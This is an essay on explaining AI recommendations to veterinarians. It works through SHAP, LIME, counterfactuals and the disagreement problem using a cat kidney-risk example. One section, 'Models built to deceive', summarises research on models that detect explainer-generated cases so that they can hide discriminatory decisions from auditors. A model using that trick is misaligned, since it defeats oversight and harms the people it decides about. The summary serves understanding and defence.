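# Explaining algorithmic recommendations to clinicians, and whether a veterinarian can know why a model advised something

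## What a veterinarian is asking when asking why

Explainability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies why a model produced a particular output. In medicine, the person asking is usually a clinician with a patient waiting and a decision to make. Veterinarians are now in the same position, because software reads their radiographs, scores blood results, raises alerts about cows and drafts lists of possible diagnoses. Most research on explaining such output concerns human doctors and human patients. Eryol (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, borrows concepts from that research but does not treat it as direct evidence about veterinary practice, which seems right.

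Suppose a twelve-year-old cat has lost some weight, and her vet tests her blood and urine. The practice's software runs the results through a model and shows a 70% risk of chronic kidney disease, compared with 10% for the average cat. Chronic kidney disease is a lasting loss of kidney function that many old cats develop. The software also recommends starting treatment, which here means a special diet and regular rechecks, and the vet asks why.

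The model is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an output. Here the inputs are the cat's age, her weight, her creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly), the concentration of her urine, which tends to fall as the kidneys fail, and a list of the tests the clinic ordered. The maker got the rule that leads from these to 70% by training the model, not by writing the rule down. In training, a program went through the records of many past cats, each labeled "diseased" or "healthy", and adjusted the numbers inside the model until its outputs came close to the labels. In older kinds of machine learning, people often choose and prepare the inputs by hand. *Review of applications of deep learning in veterinary diagnostics and animal health* (Xiao, Dhand and colleagues, 2025) explains that deep learning uses networks with many layers, which extract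 useful patterns from raw data such as the pixels of a radiograph.

A model learns any errors in its labels. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of dogs in which networks sorted ultrasound images into five stages of chronic kidney disease, with an average accuracy of only 0.46. They point out that ultrasound may be a poor way to stage the disease, in which case the labels were unreliable.

### Four different questions

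The vet's "why" could mean any of these:

- The input question: which inputs moved the output from 10% to 70%?
- The computation question: what did the model do with those inputs?
- The disease question: what in the cat makes the output true, if it is true?
- The action question: why should the vet act on it?

Suppose the software reports that creatinine moved the output most. That answers the input question but doesn't show how the model used creatinine. The model might add something for each input separately, or it might count creatinine only when the urine is dilute, and two such models could give the same output for this cat and different outputs for the next one. The answer doesn't settle the disease question either, because dehydration raises creatinine and a heavily muscled cat can have a high value with healthy kidneys.

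Suppose the maker gives the vet every number inside the model, and she works through the arithmetic and gets 70% herself. She now knows what the model computed. But the arithmetic would have given the same result if the lab had mixed up two blood tubes, so she has learned nothing new about the cat's kidneys.

The vet can check whether the cat has kidney disease by examining her. An ultrasound shows small, misshapen kidneys, and creatinine is still high when the vet repeats the test. The diagnosis now looks sound, but the model never had the scan and may have based its output on something else. If the clinics that supplied the training records ordered a particular kidney test only for cats they already suspected had the disease, the presence of that test in a cat's record predicts disease. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has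 nothing to do with the disease. The model can be right about this cat because her record lists that test.

The action question brings in things that no blood test measures. The recommendation on the screen is a separate output from the 70%, because somebody chose a cut-off above which the software recommends treatment. Write p for the probability of disease, B for the benefit of treating a cat that has it, and C for the cost of treating a cat that does not, with money and refused meals included. Treatment is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when p is greater than C/(B + C). If the benefit is four times the cost, the cut-off is 20%, and this cat is far above it. If the cost is three times the benefit, the cut-off is 75%, and the same cat with the same 70% falls short. (The vet may also prefer to repeat the blood test in a few weeks, an option this sum leaves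 out.)

She might have a decent answer to the action question but to none of the others. If someone had followed earlier cats with outputs near 70% and found that about 70 in 100 had the disease, she would have a reason to take the number seriously. People disagree about whether that is reason enough when nobody knows how the model produced the number.

People who ask for explainable AI often fail to distinguish these questions. In its December 2025 policy position, the British Veterinary Association (BVA) calls for tools that can show "what data has been used and how to reach a conclusion". That covers the input and computation questions. A kidney model could meet this demand in full, and the vet would still have to work out whether the cat is ill and whether to treat it. The BVA holds the vet responsible for that decision. It separately asks developers to explain how they validated a tool,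 which comes closer to what the vet needs for the action question.

### Words for explanations

When a vet does get an explanation, it is often post hoc, meaning that it comes from a separate method applied to the model afterward. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose own rules or curves a person can read directly.

A local explanation concerns one output for one patient, for example, that creatinine raised this cat's predicted risk more than any other factor. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example, that creatinine matters most across all cats, followed by age. The two are easy to confuse, but a model that relies mainly on creatinine for most cats may have based one cat's 70% risk estimate mainly on her weight loss.

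A faithful explanation reports what drove the model's output, while a plausible one is one that a clinician finds convincing. "High creatinine and dilute urine" will convince nearly any vet, because textbooks list those signs. If the output was driven by which tests the clinic ordered, that explanation is plausible but unfaithful. "The clinic ordered a kidney test" would be faithful and, though it would sound absurd, much more useful to the vet, because it would warn her not to rely on the output. Vets can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires testing the model, which a busy practice has no means of doing.

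The worry behind the distinction is overreliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong. Eryol expects this to differ by tool. With a risk score, the vet may trust the number too much. With an image reader, she may stop looking carefully at the image herself, and with a language model, she may trust fluent reasoning that has no support. Eryol says these risks are theoretical and that nobody has yet properly tested them in veterinary clinics.

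### Secret, unreadable or too complex

A vet may be unable to see how a model reached its output for several reasons. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished between deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Her examples included spam filters and credit scores, but the distinction also applies readily to veterinary models.

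Suppose the kidney model is a simple points score, with so many points for high creatinine and so many for age, which the maker keeps as a trade secret. The maker's staff can follow it but the vet cannot, and publishing one page would solve the problem. If the maker instead publishes the program code, a vet who does not read code still cannot follow the model, though a colleague who does could explain it to her in an afternoon. If the model is a network with several million internal numbers, the maker can publish all of them, and its own engineers will still be unable to explain in readable terms how they combine to make 70%.

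A black box is a model that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. The secret points score is a black box to the vet, and the huge network is a black box to everyone. Published code that a particular vet cannot read is not a black box, because the vet could be taught to read it. The difference between secrecy and complexity matters because a company that promises to "open the box" by disclosing everything removes only the secrecy.

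Lack of technical knowledge is common. Li and Lai (2026), in *The adoption paradox for veterinary professionals in China*, surveyed 455 people, most of them vets, between May and July 2025. Of the 323 who had used AI at work, 144 (44.6%) described themselves as not very familiar or completely unfamiliar with it. Training could help them, but it would not meet the BVA's further wish that vets, their teams and animal owners all find a tool's processes easy to understand, at least where the tool is a large network.

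### Where vets meet this advice, and how often

Much of the research concerns models that read radiographs. Xiao and colleagues describe a network trained on 22,000 chest radiographs of dogs and cats to recognise 15 types of lesion. The network made significantly fewer errors than veterinarians, but showing vets its results before they answered did not significantly improve their performance. The researchers attributed this to scepticism.

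Risk scores like the cat's 70% draw on blood values, examination findings or the patient's history. Some predict recovery rather than disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* (Saberi, Abbood and colleagues, 2026) lists a model built on 162 dogs that had surgery for a slipped disc. It predicted with 89% accuracy whether a dog would walk again, but its developers checked it only on their own cases. Xiao and colleagues report that machine learning on farms predicts oestrus and calving, detects lameness and monitors disease, and that results from sensors on the cows typically reach people as alerts. Deep learning has rarely been used for livestock by comparison, with dogs and cats making up 84% of the studies they found.

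Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Many vets use general-purpose ones. In Li and Lai's survey, the most common tools were DeepSeek (67.5%) and Doubao (52.5%), while veterinary platforms such as MiniVet were less common (20.2%).

Estimates of how many vets use AI vary widely depending on who runs the survey and who answers it. BVA's *1 in 5 vets is already using artificial intelligence in daily work* (2025) put the share in the UK at 21%. Webb's *'Be positive on AI use'* (2026) reports from the same survey that 73% were not using it and 40% had no plans to. Radiography was the most common use, at 44%, followed by laboratory diagnostics at 27%. Since only 21% of vets use AI at all, these must be shares of users, which would put AI-assisted radiography at about 9% of all vets surveyed. BVA's *Views from our members*, a page of survey statistics,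 still lists the 21%. Vet Times' *BVA launches toolkit to support vets in using AI safely and ethically* (2026) reports newer findings on other questions. In these, 46.6% of vets said their workplace had no policy on AI, and vets estimated that 15% of clients consult AI about their pets' health.

North American figures are far higher. Digitail's *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026) reports that 83.7% of 1,730 respondents in the United States and Canada used AI in practice, up from 39.2% in 2024. Digitail sells veterinary software and initiated the survey, though the American Animal Hospital Association administered it. The respondents include support staff, and Li and Lai report that only 24.3% of the 2024 respondents were veterinarians. The most common use was writing up clinical records, followed by client messages, and diagnostic tools were less common. A program that writes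 up a consultation gives no advice about the animal, so 83.7% greatly overstates how many people face the problem the cat's vet faces. Today's Veterinary Business reported another 2026 survey that found AI in nearly 48% of general practices, again mainly for records and administration.

In China, by contrast, Li and Lai found that 71.0% of respondents had used AI at work. Respondents most often named diagnosis and treatment as an application (50.1%), but the question didn't separate tools they had used from tools they only knew of. Recruitment took place partly at a conference, which may have attracted keener users. *Perceptions of AI in veterinary medicine* found less use in its very small Hong Kong survey, where 10 of the 15 practising vets had never used AI for veterinary tasks.

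### What is different about animals

A person with failing kidneys can tell a doctor about thirst and nausea, but a cat's vet has to rely on what the owner has noticed, such as how much the cat drinks. This makes the disease harder to identify, and vets often can't confirm their diagnosis. Saberi and colleagues note that in brain disease, for example, vets frequently cannot get the tissue sample needed for confirmation. Without that confirmation, the labels that developers use to train their models are less reliable.

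The owner also decides, and usually pays, so the vet has to justify the decision to someone who is neither the patient nor a clinician. Eryol describes veterinary decisions as a three-way relationship between vet, animal and owner, and cites a survey of 1,122 small-animal vets in which cost was one of the main influences on care. C in the sum above therefore varies between owners even when the disease is the same, and a recommendation with a fixed cut-off doesn't account for this.

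Saberi and colleagues single out prognostic tools as an ethical concern because they could influence the decision to euthanise an animal, which cannot be reversed. Regulatory routes for veterinary tools are limited, with no general requirement for approval before sale. If a model gives a dog a poor chance of walking again and the owner chooses euthanasia, nobody will find out whether the model was right. Scans can also mislead about welfare, since dogs and cats may live acceptably with spinal damage that looks severe on an image. Eryol recommends separating the biomedical facts from the welfare assessment, the owner's values and the ethical judgement, which is close to separating the disease question from the action question.

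Veterinary patients vary widely in species, breed and size, and the datasets are often small. The BVA warns that tools may perform worse for species and breeds that are scarce in the training data. Saberi and colleagues cite a model for predicting a spinal cord disorder that is based on 45 dogs, all of one breed. The 10% on the vet's screen is also an average over a particular group of cats. If most of them were young shorthairs and her patient is an elderly Persian, a breed prone to inherited kidney cysts, that average is a poor comparison.

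## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A bar chart is usually used to show how much each input contributed to a prediction, with one bar for each input. The length of a bar is the input's attribution, or its share in that one output. Attributions start from a reference output called the baseline, which here is the 10% for the average cat. The output for this cat is 70%, so her bars have to account for the 60-point difference.

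The division would be easy if the model added a fixed amount for each input, but inputs often act together. High creatinine is more worrying when the urine is dilute, because a cat that is merely dehydrated should produce concentrated urine. A model may well have learned this from its training records. Part of the 60 points then belongs to creatinine and urine jointly, and somebody has to decide how to split it.

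### The cat's 60 points

Suppose the kidney model has only three inputs: creatinine (C, which earlier stood for a cost), urine specific gravity (U) and age (A). Specific gravity measures how concentrated the urine is. The table lists the risk the model predicts when it has only some of this cat's values.

| Inputs known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| C | 30% |
| U | 20% |
| A | 15% |
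| C and U | 60% |
| C and A | 40% |
| U and A | 25% |
| C, U and A | 70% |

Now reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far each one moves the risk. In the order creatinine, urine, age:

- creatinine moves it from 10% to 30%, which is 20 points
- urine moves it from 30% to 60%, which is 30 points
- age moves it from 60% to 70%, which is 10 points

In the order age, urine, creatinine:

- age moves it from 10% to 15%, which is 5 points
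- urine moves it from 15% to 25%, which is 10 points
- creatinine moves it from 25% to 70%, which is 45 points

Both orders account for all 60 points, but creatinine gets 20 in one and 45 in the other, and there is no reason to prefer either order. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley faced the same problem in deciding how players who win something together should share it. He averaged each player's contribution over every possible order. The four remaining orders give creatinine 20, 40, 45 and 25 points, so its average over all six is 32.5. Urine averages 20 and age 7.5, and the three averages add up to 60.

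An input's average effect over all the orders is its Shapley value. For a model with n inputs, the value for input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the model has only those inputs. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1), and the sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the number of points that i adds to S. Creatinine comes first in two of the six orders, after urine alone in one, after age alone in one, and last in two, so its value is (2 × 20 + 40 + 25 + 2 × 45)/6, which is again 32.5.

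Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a general method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and if someone changes the model so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. People often cite the proof as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it holds only once you have defined what it means for an input to be unknown, and it assumes that an explanation should be a sum.

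Two models can work differently and still produce the same Shapley chart. In the table, creatinine alone adds 20 points and urine alone adds 10, but together they add 50. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 20 points equally between them. A different model that always added 32.5 points for this creatinine, 20 for this urine and 7.5 for this age would produce the same bar chart. But with only creatinine known, that model would give 42.5%, while the original would give 30%. A vet can't tell from the chart which of the two models she has, so the computation question remains unanswered.

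### Filling in an unknown input

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills it in. To get the 30% for creatinine alone, it can keep our cat's creatinine and take the urine and age values from each cat in a reference group in turn. It runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. Filling each gap once, with the group's average value, takes less computation.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values differently. Their definition takes the borrowed values from cats that resemble ours in the inputs already known, such as the urine and age typical of cats with the same creatinine. Because these values are hard to estimate, they offer the simpler borrowing as an approximation, which assumes that the inputs are unrelated.

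The two versions can give quite different charts. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares them on simple additive models and finds that the matching version can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. In one example, the unused input gets as much credit as one the model does use, because the two are correlated. The chart for a kidney model that ignores body weight could therefore show a bar for weight loss, since cats with failing kidneys tend to lose weight. That might be acceptable to someone studying the disease, but it is misleading to a vet who wants to know what the model did. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also reports that the matching version is highly sensitive to sparse data.

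The choice of reference group matters just as much. Suppose it consists entirely of twelve-year-old cats that otherwise resemble the average cat. The baseline is then the 15% in the table's row for age alone. Creatinine adds 25 points if it comes before urine and 45 if it comes after, so it gets 35. Urine adds 10 or 30 and gets 20. Age gets nothing, because our cat and the reference cats are equally old. The bars now read 35, 20 and 0 instead of 32.5, 20 and 7.5, and they add up to 55, though neither the cat nor the model has changed. (Real twelve-year-olds also have worse kidneys than young cats, so the true baseline would be higher still and the other two bars would probably shrink.)

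I don't think either chart is wrong.

The bars show why the cat's risk differs from that of a reference group, which could be cats in general or only other old cats. A vet will usually care more about the comparison with other old cats, but needs to know which comparison the bars show. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) calculates attributions for the same case under several reference distributions and concludes that, while each could be reasonable in some circumstances, they are "far from interchangeable". Which to use is still an open question. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the inputs left out of a calculation and treats all of them as suboptimal.

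The baseline also affects how to read a missing bar. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model adds up weighted inputs and those inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. A cat with exactly average creatinine would therefore get no creatinine bar, however heavily the model relies on creatinine.

Finally, the credit each input gets depends on which output the vet asks about. Suppose the software recommends treatment above a risk of 50% and fills every gap with values from a single typical cat. Only the two rows of the table that contain both creatinine and urine pass 50%. If the software explains the recommendation instead of the risk, creatinine and urine get half the credit each and age gets none. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found such conflicts between explanations of a model's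 probability, its log-odds (another scale for the same risk) and its yes-or-no decision. The explanations could differ on which input mattered most, and even on whether an input counted for or against.

### LIME

A year before SHAP, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that skips the orders altogether. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works like this:

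1. Make many altered copies of the cat by changing her inputs at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is large if the copy is close to the real cat and small if it is not.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, so that it matches best where the weights are large.

The numbers in the simple model are the attributions. LIME finds the simple model g that minimizes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the real model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the cat and σ controls how fast the weight fades. Someone has to choose σ, because nothing about the cat determines it.

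LIME's results can differ from SHAP's. Suppose each copy swaps some of the cat's values for typical ones, and σ is so small that only copies with at most one swap count. Swapping creatinine takes the risk from 70% to 25%, swapping urine takes it to 40%, and swapping age takes it to 60%. LIME therefore gives 45, 30 and 10. These add up to 85 points, more than the 60 to be divided, because the joint effect of creatinine and urine is counted in full for each. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights makes LIME's fit reproduce the Shapley values. With three inputs, this means weighting the table's six partly known rows equally and forcing the fit to match the 10% and the 70% exactly. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, works this way.

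Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no simple sum will describe the real model faithfully if that model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, and they suggested showing the user how well the simple model fits. LIME also generates the copies at random, so a second run on the same cat may not give quite the same bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME.

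LIME can still be very useful for catching shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A bar for "clinic ordered a kidney test" would alert the cat's vet to a shortcut in the same way, if the software showed it to her.

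### What would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose the cat's creatinine is 230 micromoles per litre and the software recommends treatment when its prediction is above 50%. A program can lower the creatinine step by step, rerun the model each time, and report that at 180 there would have been no alert.

The counterfactual shows the vet how close the call was, which the bars don't. If the alert had disappeared at 225, simply repeating the blood test could reverse it, so she would be wise to do that before changing the cat's diet. A counterfactual also needs no reference group, because it compares the cat with an altered version of the same cat.

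There is usually more than one counterfactual, though. In the table, a typical urine value would also bring the risk below 50%, to 40%, while a typical age would leave it at 60%. If the software displays only the creatinine counterfactual, the vet may conclude that creatinine alone determined the result. Some counterfactuals, such as "had the cat been four years old", are also useless in practice. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) combines the two approaches, using Shapley values to find which inputs work for or against a classification.

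### Attributions are not treatment advice

Bars and counterfactuals describe how the model's output depends on its inputs. They don't show what causes the disease or whether changing an input would help the animal, so "had creatinine been 180, no alert" is not a goal for treatment. Creatinine builds up because of kidney disease rather than causing it. If the cat is dehydrated, a vet can lower her creatinine with fluids, and the predicted risk will fall, but her damaged kidneys will be no better.

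*Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals* (Burton, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used SHAP to explain 1,000 predictions about whether an animal would die within 28 days of a consultation. The models used the vet's notes along with details such as age. Mentions of vaccines pushed the prediction towards "alive", but this doesn't mean that vaccinating a dying animal would save it. The researchers point out that vets don't usually vaccinate severely ill animals. Phrases such as "palliative" and "quality of life" pushed the prediction towards "dead", so it partly reflected what the vet already thought.

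The mistake is much easier to make when the input is a clinical measurement. In *From Prediction to Precision*, Cetintav and Yalcin (2025) trained models on 299 records of horses with colic (acute abdominal pain) to predict whether each horse would live or die. The model they chose to explain was 86% accurate. They used SHAP to explain its predictions for two horses that had died. For one, the largest attributions towards death were total protein in the blood (+0.12), pulse (+0.06) and a swollen abdomen (+0.05). They suggest that a vet could use these to prioritise aggressive fluid therapy, circulatory support and abdominal imaging. For the other, the site of the lesion and the temperature of the legs raised the prediction of death, so they suggest immediate surgical exploration. They conclude that SHAP lets vets tailor treatment to the individual horse.

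That conclusion doesn't follow from what they did. The treatments may be sensible, but the reasons for them come from what vets already know about colic. The study compared no treatments, and the bars would look the same if fluids had no effect on survival. The researchers also counted euthanised horses as having died, so part of an attribution may reflect what leads owners and vets to give up, the price of surgery included. And they name pulse as a top contributor in the second horse and speak of cardiovascular trouble, although its attribution was −0.1, meaning that it lowered the predicted risk of death. (Elsewhere they do describe it as stabilising.)

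In dairy research, *Machine Learning and SHapley Additive exPlanation-Based Interpretation for Predicting Mastitis* also moves within one sentence from an input's influence on predictions to how far it affects mastitis, an infection or inflammation of the udder. Sometimes a bar does point to a cause. *Assessment of reproductive performance in dairy cows using explainable machine learning* describes a model of liver fluke infection in cats in which the strongest inputs were living in a flood-prone area, eating fish remnants and annual rainfall. Keeping cats from eating raw fish should help, because that is how they catch this fluke. But we know this from the parasite's life cycle, not from the chart, which displays fish and rainfall in the same way.

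### Methods that disagree

Because so many choices are involved, different methods explain the same output differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how often this happens. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into it. The interviewees mostly ignored the exact numbers and counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top inputs, their order or the direction of their effect differed.

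The researchers then ran six methods on models for tables, text and images. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order for some defendants. On a network that sorted news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches of a picture (rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

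Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose the kidney model's risk stops rising once creatinine is very high. A tiny change in the cat's creatinine then has no effect, so a plain gradient gives creatinine no credit, while its Shapley value may still be 32.5. Both results are true of the model, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from the cat's current value and the Shapley value covers the whole distance from the baseline. But both are presented as a bar chart labelled "importance", which can hide this difference.

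The way people handled disagreements between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on. When the two disagreed, participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and one of the gradient methods only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

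In the paper's best-known result, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, and the study did not recruit clinicians, so it is weak evidence of how vets would behave. There is better evidence that explanation methods disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

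### Models built to deceive

LIME and SHAP work by running the model on made-up cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, realised that a dishonest developer could exploit this, because made-up cases often look unlike real ones. They built models with a detector that classified each case as real or made up. The models decided cases classified as real purely on race or, in one dataset, gender, and used a harmless input for the rest. Real people would therefore get discriminatory decisions, but the explanations would be based mostly on harmless ones.

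They tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With one harmless input, the trick made LIME give the top attribution to that input instead of race in 100% of test cases for the defendants and communities, and instead of gender in 91% for the loans. SHAP was a little harder to deceive. With one harmless input, the trick succeeded in 84% of cases for defendants, 100% for communities and 85% for loans. With two, the rates for defendants and communities fell to 67% and 71%. The models built to deceive SHAP also matched the original discriminatory decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to deceive LIME matched them in every case.

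A veterinary version might recommend treatment according to whether the cat has insurance, while its bars show creatinine as the main reason. A company that runs the explanation software itself wouldn't need this attack, because it could simply change the bars. The attack matters when someone outside the company, such as a regulator, tests the model with their own copy of LIME or SHAP. Using both gives some protection, because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Researchers were still working on defences against the attack six years later, in papers such as *SHLIME* (2025).

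The underlying weakness also affects models that were not designed to deceive. When the software borrows values from other cats, it can create a record of a cat with severely raised creatinine, well-concentrated urine and the age of a kitten. The training records may contain no such cat, in which case nobody has checked the model's output for one, yet that output still enters the average used to draw the bars. The software creates more of these impossible records when a model has more inputs and when those inputs are more closely related.

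## What happens when there are thousands of inputs

A kidney model with three inputs gives the vet three bars to look at, but many models have far more inputs. A temperature sensor in a cow's stomach that records every ten minutes produces 1,008 readings a week. The average human hospital record in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) held about 138,000 separate pieces of data at admission. A cat's record is smaller, but several years of blood results, weights, prescriptions and typed notes could easily reach 2,000 items. Home sensors, such as the litter box in *Enhancing Detection of Feline Chronic Kidney Disease Through Smart Litter Box Monitoring*, would add more.

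Suppose a new version of the kidney model takes 2,000 inputs about the same cat and again outputs 70%, against the same 10% baseline. The software still has 60 percentage points to divide, but now it must divide them among 2,000 inputs.

### Too many combinations

An exact Shapley value needs the model's output for every possible group of known inputs. Three inputs make 8 groups. Each extra input doubles the number, so 20 inputs make about a million groups and 2,000 make about 10^602. No computer can work through 10^602 groups, so the software has to estimate the value.

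One way to estimate an input's contribution is to average what it adds across a random sample of the possible orders. In the three-input model, creatinine added between 20 and 45 points depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 11. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so 100 random orders would give creatinine's 32.5 points to within about 1 point. The experiments in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) fit this pattern, with the variance of the estimates roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples.

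An error of 1 point is acceptable for a bar of 32.5 but far too large for a bar of 0.025. If an input's contribution varies from order to order with a standard deviation of half a point, a single order gets the error down to half the input's true share when that share is 1 point, but it takes 1,600 orders when the share is 0.025. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves more generally that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the share when every measurement contains some noise. Each order of 2,000 inputs takes 2,000 runs of the model, so 1,600 orders take 3.2 million runs, and the software must repeat them for every reference cat it borrows values from. With fewer runs, the ranking of the small bars depends partly on chance.

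It helps a lot if the software follows each group of inputs it samples with the group of all the inputs it left out, a method described in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026). For orders, this means running each one backwards as well. In the three-input model, creatinine gets 20 points in the order creatinine, urine, age and 45 in the reverse order, and the average is 32.5, which is exactly right. Any other order and its reverse also give all three correct values, because no effect in that model depends on all three inputs at once. Real models are rarely this simple, so one such pair is rarely enough to get exact values. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that when the inputs' effects simply add up, KernelSHAP's estimate is exact once it has tried about as many different groups as there are inputs.

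Another way is to use the model's structure. For example, there are exact methods for models built from decision trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) calculates nearly exact values for 1,000 inputs when the inputs' effects multiply in a particular way, with a guaranteed limit on the error. But in one of its tests, the software filled every gap with values from eight training cases. The guarantee covers only the comparison with those eight, not how well they represent other cases. A vet could therefore get a very precise account of how her cat differs from eight others without knowing whether those eight are typical.

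### A top ten that covers a sixth

Faster computers might solve the estimation problem, but the vet would still have 2,000 bars to read. At two seconds a bar, that would take her over an hour, so her screen will probably show only the largest few.

Suppose the ten largest attributions are 1 point each. Together they account for 10 of the 60 points, and the other 1,990 inputs share the remaining 50, an average of about 0.025 each. Every bar on the screen is correct. But if the model simply adds up its inputs, a vet who rejected all ten reasons and replaced those inputs with typical values would lower the cat's predicted risk only from 70% to 60%, and the software would still recommend treatment.

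The top ten inputs cover an even smaller share when some inputs lower the risk. The 60 points could be the difference between 200 points upward and 140 points downward. The same top ten would then cover 10 of 340 points of movement, about 3%. An extra bar for "all other inputs" would read 50 whether or not any of them lowered the risk. Two extra bars, one for the remaining upward points and one for the downward points, would show the difference and add little to the chart. The vet would want to know this because a prediction that balances two large sums can change a lot if part of the record is missing.

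In an early real case, Rajkomar and colleagues trained neural networks on 216,221 adult stays at two American academic hospitals to predict death, readmission and length of stay. Predictions of death made one day after admission scored 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. A conventional warning score with 28 inputs scored 0.85 and 0.86. This is a good reason to want models that use whole records, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra inputs, because the conventional score was also a simpler type of model.

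Rajkomar and colleagues chose a woman with metastatic breast cancer, whose record contained 175,639 pieces of data, to illustrate an explanation. One day after admission, the model estimated her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from the conventional score. She died ten days after admission. The display highlighted notes about fluid and infection around her lungs, her antibiotics, a nurse's record of a high risk of pressure ulcers, and the word "pleurx", a brand of chest tube.

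Any clinician would find those reasons convincing. But even a hundred highlighted items would be less than 0.06% of her record, and the highlights don't show how much of the 19.9% would remain without them. The highlights also came from networks that the researchers trained separately on each type of data, because the same facts appeared in several places, while the accuracy figures are for a combination of three kinds of model. Rajkomar and colleagues fairly called the example a proof of concept. Methods have improved since 2018, but a display of a few dozen items still leaves out nearly everything in a record of that size.

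### Twelve readings of the same thing

Much of the information in a long record is repeated. Suppose creatinine still accounts for 32.5 points, urine for 20 and age for 7.5, but the cat's record has twelve monthly creatinine readings because she was on a drug that needed monitoring. If the readings share the credit equally, each gets about 2.7 points. The chart now shows urine first, age second and the creatinine readings in places three to fourteen. A vet glancing at it would conclude that creatinine hardly mattered, although it contributed more than half of the 60 points.

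Repeated readings also make it harder to fill in unknown inputs. Borrowing values from any reference cat breaks the correlations between readings, which borrowing from matching cats would keep. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes that people mostly use the first method.

Separating related inputs creates records that no real animal would have. If the software adds the 2,000 inputs in random order, about 85% of the partly filled records mix some of this cat's twelve creatinine readings with some of another cat's. The model might receive 230 for January, 95 for February and 230 again for March, a pattern that real kidneys don't produce.

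Keeping the correlations avoids most of these animals but can give credit to inputs the model never uses. If the model uses only the latest creatinine reading, breaking the correlations gives that reading all 32.5 points, which is correct. Keeping them spreads the credit over all twelve readings, because a cat's earlier readings roughly predict her latest one. Matching cats are also very hard to find. If the software knows 50 inputs, and each is either high or low, there are about 10^15 possible combinations, far more than there are cats. The software must use a second model to guess the missing values, and that model's errors affect the bars too.

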